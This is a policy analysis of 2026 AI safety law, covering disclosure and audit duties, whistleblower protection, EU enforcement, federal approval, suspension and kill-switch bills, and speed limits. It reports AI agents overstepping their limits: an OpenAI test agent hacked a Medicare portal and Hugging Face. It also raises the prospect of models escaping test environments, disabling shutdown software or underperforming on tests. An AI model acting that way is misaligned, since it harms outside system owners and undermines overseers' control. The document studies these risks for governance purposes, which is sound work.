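In California and New York, companies report on their own compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm briefing, describes the Illinois law as a shift from self-reporting towards independent verification. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

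The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and may restrict notes and copies. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

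The audit is narrower than a safety inspection. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the part of the act that covers frameworks, model reports and false statements, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. The duty to report incidents is in a different part, so the auditor has to check it only to the extent that the company's own framework covers incidents. Even the state's attorney general receives the redacted report, and can get more on request only if the redaction rules allow it. A lawsuit might force the company to hand over the rest.

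Illinois's audits start a year after the deadline in the September accord. However, a large developer that skips an audit can owe $1 million, while the accord has no penalty for missing its deadline.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are likely to know about a false safety claim long before any official does. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

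The rules of proof favour the employee. Someone who sues has to show that reporting more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update whoever made the report every month on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to brief a director whom the complaint accuses.

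Illinois copied the internal reporting channel and the ban on retaliation but left out the special rules of proof. New York's final act has no whistleblower section.

The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for reporting AI Act violations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees and contractors can use it, and officials can send follow-up questions without learning who is answering. The inbox matters because the EU's ordinary complaints form is not anonymous and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

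### Hearings and subpoenas

A legislature can question companies without passing a new disclosure law. Congressional committees can invite executives to testify and, if they refuse, issue a subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Lying to a committee can be a federal crime.

Companies file only what a disclosure form requires, so hearings are useful for questions the form leaves out, including ones prompted by something senators read in the newspaper the week before. At the chip-export hearings in early December, senators asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a personal relationship that no AI disclosure statute would have covered.

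Hearings depend on who runs the committee. A majority that likes the industry may never call one, and if a witness defies a subpoena, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute for contempt. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could then demand the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, though a president can resist such demands for a long time. Hearings can expose a problem, but they happen too irregularly to replace a quarterly report.

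Parliaments elsewhere have similar tools. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the OpenAI breach on 23 November. Most of the detailed timeline that outsiders have comes from those pages.

### Enforcement so far

New York's and Illinois's laws have not started, so the evidence comes from Europe and California.

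The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and the AI Office can follow up by testing the company's model.

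Before it had these powers, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer information. Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told it about breaches by their models in July before making them public. In October, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the AI Office had found those voluntary explanations inadequate and had sent both companies formal requests. The Office had not announced any finding or fine at that point. If the report is right, it is fairly good evidence that compulsory powers are useful.

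Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new tools early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Help Net Security reported that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

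California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the investigation also covered other incidents. The previous week, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

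Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice. It could bring both claims without SB 53, because they rest on general law. SB 53 doesn't replace such claims, and its ban on misleading safety statements could in principle support a separate claim.

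OpenAI had publicised the July attack itself and called it a "warning shot". After the lawsuit, other companies might decide it is safer to say less, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is a good test of the American laws because its dates are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from papers tabled in parliament.

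Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

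Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The damage was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected strongly to the delay between breach and notice, which was 84 days according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

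If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before the email. A 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August, nearly four weeks before the email. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That explanation might have justified some delay in California, where the act doesn't define "discovering". It would have helped less in New York or Illinois, where a company can't wait for certainty once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief.

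Most of the delay came in the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and none of these deadlines would have shortened that period. The time limit starts later for a company that monitors its agents poorly. The laws address this only indirectly, by requiring the safety framework to describe how the company identifies incidents.

The bigger problem is that the breach almost certainly wasn't reportable under any of the three state laws:

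| What counts as an incident | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, causing death or injury | No. The agent entered a government system, and nobody reported any access to OpenAI's parameters |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of event, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt |
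| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Probably not. The agent got around Medicare's blocks, and no account describes it deceiving OpenAI |

Only SB 53 was in force of the three, and it would have covered the model only if the model exceeded 10^26 operations. Cutting its reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have changed nothing, because the duty to report never arose.

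A broader definition could include any case where a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That would have covered both this breach and the Hugging Face attack. It would also produce many trivial reports, and a small state office could miss the important ones. Aviation-style reporting of near misses still seems worthwhile, because a harmless intrusion shows the same failure of control as a harmful one. New York may be able to move toward this kind of reporting without a new statute, since its AI office can consider additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency.

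It is less clear whether European rules would require a report. An incident involving an old statistics portal with no patient data does not closely match those listed in the Code of Practice. But providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control, so the AI Office would have grounds to ask questions even if no report was due.

Australia might still not have been told, because the state laws send reports to state officials, not to the victim. California's act allows those officials to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which may be broad enough to include them. The Australian government now plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027. It will also have to improve how it handles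 incoming notices, since a notice sent within 72 hours achieves little if it takes another nine days to reach the people in charge.

### Criticisms and replies

Companies write the standard by which officials will judge them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law may reward vagueness, because a careless company with a vague framework is less likely to be penalized for breaking its promises than a cautious company with a precise one. New York's act at least requires developers to describe "in detail" how they manage these risks.

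Supporters can reply that a published promise, backed by a fine for breaking it, is better than a voluntary one, and that nobody in a legislature knew in 2025 what the right technical standard would be. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one quietly weakens its plan. These are decent arguments for starting with disclosure, but they get weaker every year as officials collect evidence they could use to write minimum standards.

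Europe's Code of Practice contains more detailed commitments, but not every company has accepted them. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, that X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused. The duties in the Act bind all of these companies, whether or not they signed the Code.

AI auditors have no settled rules like those accountants use to check a balance sheet, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. It also requires experience with frontier model safety, which few people outside the companies have.

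The narrow scope of the Illinois audit helps with this. An auditor can use records to check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, without needing a theory of what makes a model safe. Auditors must also describe their methods in the report, so other auditors can adopt the better ones. But the company still picks the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, which gives the auditor some incentive to please it. The ban on payment by results doesn't remove that incentive. Assigning auditors, or paying them from the fees the state already collects, would reduce it more.

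Disclosure alone does not stop a company from doing anything dangerous, which is the most important objection to relying on it for democratic control. In California, a company whose framework permits it could publish an accurate report that its new model is dangerous and release the model the same day without violating SB 53. Disclosure does make other kinds of control possible, because an attorney general needs facts to sue and a legislature needs them to decide what to forbid. Publication may also embarrass a company into behaving better. The EU has gone further than disclosure by giving its regulator the power to order corrections.

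## Laws that let government approve, delay or stop a model

Under the state disclosure laws, a company still decides for itself whether to release a dangerous model. Several bills before Congress would give the federal government a say in that decision, and so would proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. They involve four different powers:

- approval before release, or licensing: a company may not release a model until a public authority agrees;
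- emergency suspension: a company may release a model without asking, but an official can order it to stop;
- a compulsory shutdown switch: a company must keep the technical means to turn its model off;
- a speed limit: a company may not make its models more capable, or use them to build their successors, faster than the law allows.

Governments can use either an approval rule or a suspension power to keep a model off the market. If officials do nothing, the company must keep the model in-house under an approval rule but can release it under a suspension power.

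*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three broadest bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (with Obernolte in July) | Emergency suspension | The model goes out |
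| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval before release | The model stays in |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Safety standards, a power to block release, speed limits | A model that meets the standards goes out |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Shutdown switch, orders to slow or stop | The model keeps running |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Permanent prohibition | The ban stays |
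| Anthropic's October draft | None yet | Suspension with a court's agreement | The model goes out |

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It still includes a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

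This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the next one.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent evaluators would test it. Officials could hold the model back without evidence of danger, because the planned release alone would trigger the approval requirement. A company that failed to get approval could presumably sue, as companies can over other federal permits.

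Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. It would still be a change, because Congress would have written the rule and companies could read it. Schiff argues that voluntary promises can't replace a law, since a company that puts safety first risks falling behind one that doesn't. He called this a "collective action problem" for the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

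The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies deploy them, whether for customers or for their own staff. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that still seemed unacceptably dangerous. This divides the burden of proof, because the company has to meet the standards but the Secretary would presumably need a reason to block a model that had met them.

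OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 also includes a gate for new frontier models. It relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing body inside the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the gate's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An agency without them has to either let a backlog build up or approve models without proper review.

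#### Can officials trust the tests?

Licensing depends on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The test would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. It would also miss five dangerous models.

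The outcome then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a flagged model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't do so with this test alone, because only 45 of the 140 flagged models are dangerous, so all 140 are released. If each company must show that its model is safe, the 45 dangerous models are delayed, along with the 95 harmless ones. The five dangerous models that the test missed are released under either rule.

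One reply is to avoid writing tests into the law. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, organisations that want a licence to evaluate models would propose their own methods to the Commerce Department. They would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if they failed to warn that models they had passed were inadequately protected. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argues in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* that fixed rules can't keep up with a technology that is hard to measure and changes fast. He's probably right that methods have to change, but a flexible law doesn't create a good test, and evaluators would spend the first few years inventing their methods while using them.

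#### Who should do the testing?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private evaluators, while SAFE relies on government staff. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours private evaluators because former AI company engineers and insurance specialists could set up competing firms, and no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. These firms would also have the same incentive to please their clients as the auditors in Illinois. The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh that incentive, so the Commerce Department has to be willing to revoke licences.

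The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, and that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. The weakness of government testing is its funding. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day and a half. The July FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for its new regulator, which would collect fees from large developers only to cover the cost of registering them.

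#### Does licensing protect the incumbents?

A large company can absorb the cost of an approval process more easily than a small one, and it will have more influence over how the process works. Smaller developers already fear that the White House's secret framework will favor large companies in this way. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties only on companies that are already huge. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin argues that small innovators could then spend their time building instead of doing paperwork.

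The bill has three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | Model reports, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also a licensed evaluator that judges whether the safety measures are good enough |

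If anything, these thresholds favour newcomers too much. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier because it had no revenue yet. He would put a company in the top tier if it met either test. He also wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, whereas the bill only lets them raise it.

The worry that approval laws favor incumbents is strongest when officials decide case by case, using criteria they don't publish. If the standards are published, new companies can see what their models must meet.

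#### Delay, and models that never reach customers

Holding back a useful model denies people its benefits. For a model with cyber skills, those benefits include better security, because the same model that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the owner fix it. Anthropic gave Mythos to operators of critical infrastructure for this reason. A sensible approval law would therefore allow partial release, for example to security teams.

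Approval at release also comes too late for some dangers. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were being tested inside the company, so no release rule would have applied to them. American drug law addresses a similar problem with two checks. Before a company first tests a drug on people, it must file a plan, and it may start after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. It must then get approval before selling the drug. Requiring a similar filing before a developer uses a new model internally would cover the period before release. It would also limit delay, because the developer could proceed if the regulator did not object in time.

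How strict the law should be depends mostly on whether a mistaken release can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a short deadline for officials to act seems reasonable. The case for requiring explicit approval is much stronger when people can download the model's parameters, because the developer can't take those copies back.

### Emergency suspension

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act's definition of catastrophe is close to the one in the state laws but also covers help with cyber weapons.

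The bill uses "imminent" more loosely than usual. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk. Taken literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. Judges may well interpret the definition more narrowly.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary judgment that the danger exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip the warning if the danger was too close, but would have to justify this in writing. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons.

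| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company applies for a hearing on the provisional order | 10 days after receiving it |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the application |
| Provisional order ends | After 45 days at the latest |
| Final order ends | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |
| Court sets a schedule for a challenge to a final order | 10 days after the company sues |

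At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company all the information behind it. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and may appoint the official who presides. In court, the burden effectively shifts to the company. A federal judge in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge couldn't overturn it just because the Secretary was probably wrong.

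In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic got a letter with no details. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the order, and tell Anthropic how to fix the problem if a fix existed. It would also have had to send the order to Congress within three days. In these respects the bill would be a large improvement.

The bill would not have got Anthropic into court any sooner. No judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before a court could review them. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so voters might not learn the reasons for a six-week shutdown until it ended, if at all. Allowing a quick court review after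 a week or two would fix much of this, though the judge would have to decide with little evidence.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the bill's suspension power as the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried another way. An administration that gave a different reason, such as espionage, could probably still try export controls.

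Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so one $10 million fine a day might not make a company of its size obey. The criminal penalty probably would, because an executive who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

#### Who would raise the alarm

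A suspension power is useless if the person who holds it doesn't hear about the danger. One of the FRONTIER Act's two main sources of warning is developers, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act defines these incidents more broadly than the state laws do, and includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would probably have had to report the Medicare breach if the model was above the compute threshold.

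The other source is the licensed evaluator, which must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But only very large developers, about five companies, need such an evaluator, while the suspension power covers every developer above the compute threshold.

Nobody could make the Secretary act on a warning. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, must consult and can overrule. An administration close to the industry could therefore leave the power unused. An administration that disliked a particular company could misuse the power against it for 45 days, but couldn't issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

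#### Anthropic's October draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court becomes involved only after the government has made its decision.

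This has some merit, because a court would check the evidence before a company lost its product, and an official couldn't use the power as a punishment. But the government would have to prove its case when it knew least, using tests that may not settle the question. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That seems plausible, because in June officials took two models offline with a letter.

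Anthropic's position changed quickly. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent testing and a government power to block models deemed unsafe. Evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. On these points the outline is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft from six weeks earlier. But a blog post commits the company to much less than bill text does, and Anthropic's lobbying over actual clauses will show which version it wants.

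### A dangerous model one week before release

To compare the proposals, suppose that each is law and fully in force. A developer above every threshold plans to release a model on its own servers next Monday. This Monday, testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help and could do billions of dollars of damage. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to go ahead.

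Under the FRONTIER Act, if a company's own staff find a danger while testing a model, the company has no clear duty to warn anybody before release, because a bad test result does not count as a safety incident. The company must publish a report with its risk assessment by the day of release. The Secretary might learn about the danger only from that report, when customers are already using the model.

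If the licensed evaluator did the testing and considers the risk imminent, it has until Thursday to tell the Secretary. The Secretary would then have four days before release to issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The order could keep the model from the public while letting selected security teams use it. If the evaluator only concludes that its previous report is out of date, it has seven days to say so, and the warning may arrive on the day of release.

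So the bill stops the model if the right people find the problem and the Secretary chooses to act. Otherwise the model is released, and the Secretary can still suspend it later. The revised version keeps a power to block, so the result would probably be similar.

The developer might object, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that a rival's public model can do the same thing. The July text is unclear on whether this objection would succeed. It covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which supports the developer. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information comes from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which suggests that the sponsors did not want developers to justify one dangerous model by pointing to another.

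Under the **MONITOR Act**, the company can't release the model on Monday without the regulator's approval, even if it trusts its own safeguards. If the regulator had approved the model before the bad test, someone would have to tell officials about the result, and they would have to use their power to block the model. The approval requirement applies to release, so it would not by itself stop the company from using the model internally in the meantime.

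Under the **SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators work inside the company, so they would probably see the result the same day or produce it themselves. Under the other three proposals, officials have to wait for someone else to tell them about it. The evaluators should also have tested the model before the company's staff started using it, which might have exposed the problem weeks earlier. The Secretary can block the release.

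Under the October draft, officials would have to learn about the test result, collect evidence and persuade a judge within a week. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days if the evidence is strong. But if the company disputed the tests, it would probably release the model on Monday while the lawyers were still arguing.

Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, the White House would probably ask the company to wait, and the company would probably agree, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. That might stop the model more reliably than the October draft would, but it would depend on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the president, and the public might never find out why the model was late.

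If the developer in the example plans to publish the model's parameters, next Monday is the last day the government can usefully act, because an order on Tuesday can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Powers to suspend a model after release, on which the FRONTIER Act and the October draft partly rely, then lose most of their value.

### Compulsory shutdown switches

An order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out. In June, Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everyone but had no reliable way to turn it off only for foreigners. Narrower orders need finer controls, which companies might not build unless a law requires them to.

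Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that ignored an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

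For the bill to cover a system, training it must have cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The revenue test could be a problem because a new model hasn't earned anything yet. Whether the bill would cover a new model on release seems to depend on whether "system" means the model or the product that contains it.

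The bill would also probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A simple fix would be to drop both limits for any incident that affects an outsider's computers. In the earlier example, the bill would have no effect before Monday.

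California may go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the governor that would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and require shutdown switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise. The legislature returns on 7 December. The switches need this protection because a model that can break out of a test environment might also be able to alter the software meant to stop it. Testing them is hard, since a switch that worked on last year's model may not work on a model that is better at hacking.

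Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the proposals with emerging bipartisan backing. One reason may be that a kill switch seems to cost a company little until somebody uses it, and it doesn't delay any release.

Developers of open-weight models can't keep the ability to shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict shutdown duty would amount to a ban on publishing the parameters of covered models. Supporters should say openly whether they intend that. The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by applying its orders only to the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. An order therefore wouldn't bind someone unconnected with the developer who had already downloaded the original model. For those it does bind, an order also covers modified versions of the model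 and, in most cases, later models trained largely on its outputs.

Foreign developers are hard to reach too. The FRONTIER Act's definitions include companies that operate in "foreign commerce", so a Chinese developer that sells to Americans could fall under it. But a fine would be hard to collect if the developer has no staff or property in the United States. The government could pressure American cloud companies that host the model, but it couldn't stop the developer from publishing it in China. This limits what any American law can do about dangerous open models. It is a weaker argument against regulating the leading American companies, because their models can currently do things no other model can.

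### Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

All these powers apply to one model at a time. They work badly if a company uses each new model to build the next, with less and less human labour. Such a company could build several generations of models without releasing any, and by the time officials had tested one model, the company would be using its successor to build another.

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to address this directly. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

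Limiting a model's capabilities is the more direct approach, but it requires measuring them. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing whether it is 10% or 50% more dangerous. A company might also benefit from doing badly on the tests. Inputs, such as computing power, are easier to measure. California's recommendations include a cap on how much computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin. A data centre's operator can check how much computing power a company uses in total, but finding out what the company uses it for is harder, because an AI system writing code for a customer's website looks much like one writing code for a training run.

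Amodei's outline has a simpler possible rule, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. No one would need to prove that the model is dangerous, and the wait would end automatically. This is an advantage because the tests are so unreliable.

A fixed waiting period would slow research fairly little now, but proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 270 days, or 1.5 times as long. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 120 days, or four times as long. These are upper limits because the company could keep working with the older model during the wait.

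A company could try to avoid the rule by updating its old model every week and never finishing one that counts as new. The law would need to define how much extra training makes a model new. The FRONTIER Act partly solves a similar problem by counting later training towards its compute threshold.

Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably in part because smaller-scale research continues. If that is roughly right, pausing one step at one company achieves very little, and an effective legal limit would have to cover every leading developer and the research itself.

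Timing is SAFE's biggest weakness. The Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors as early as next summer, if nobody slows the process down. That estimate is early and could easily be wrong, but if it is right, a speed limit that began a year later would be of little use. CAISI could issue simple temporary limits on computing much sooner than detailed safety standards.

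A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop new models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill is a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research. Monitoring alone wouldn't slow the research, but officials need the measurements to set a sensible limit on it.

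The employees emphasize an international effort, and the main objection to a delay that binds only American companies is that foreign ones catch up. Amodei himself rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A wait of 60 to 90 days shortens the American lead by at most that long for each new model, but the losses add up over several generations unless other countries slow down too. That is a good reason to make the limit adjustable, and to negotiate with China while the United States still has a lead to bargain with.

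Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want to ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control". Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported their announcement in early September. Companies could not earn an exception by passing a test, and only Congress could lift the ban.

A ban on models that exceed human intelligence is hard to enforce because officials need to know when a company is about to break it. If they can only test finished models, they will discover a violation after the banned model already exists. An effective ban therefore needs an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing used or how much of the research AI systems are doing. A speed limit would control the same quantities, so the two proposals could require similar inspections. They would differ mainly in whether an agency could ever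 let a company continue.

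## Making companies pay for harm

Approval rules and speed limits apply before anyone gets hurt. A legislature can also make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave them to work out how to avoid it. The Trump administration says it prefers this approach. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But current law probably doesn't always make them liable when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

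### What a claimant has to prove

A fine is money a company owes the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt. Liability is a company's duty to pay the people it harmed. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If insurance is compulsory, a company may not operate unless an insurer has agreed to cover claims against it.

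| Rule | What the claimant must prove | If the AI did something nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine (the state claims) | The company broke a specific legal duty | The company owes nothing if it kept to its duties |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The company pays if it should have foreseen this kind of failure |
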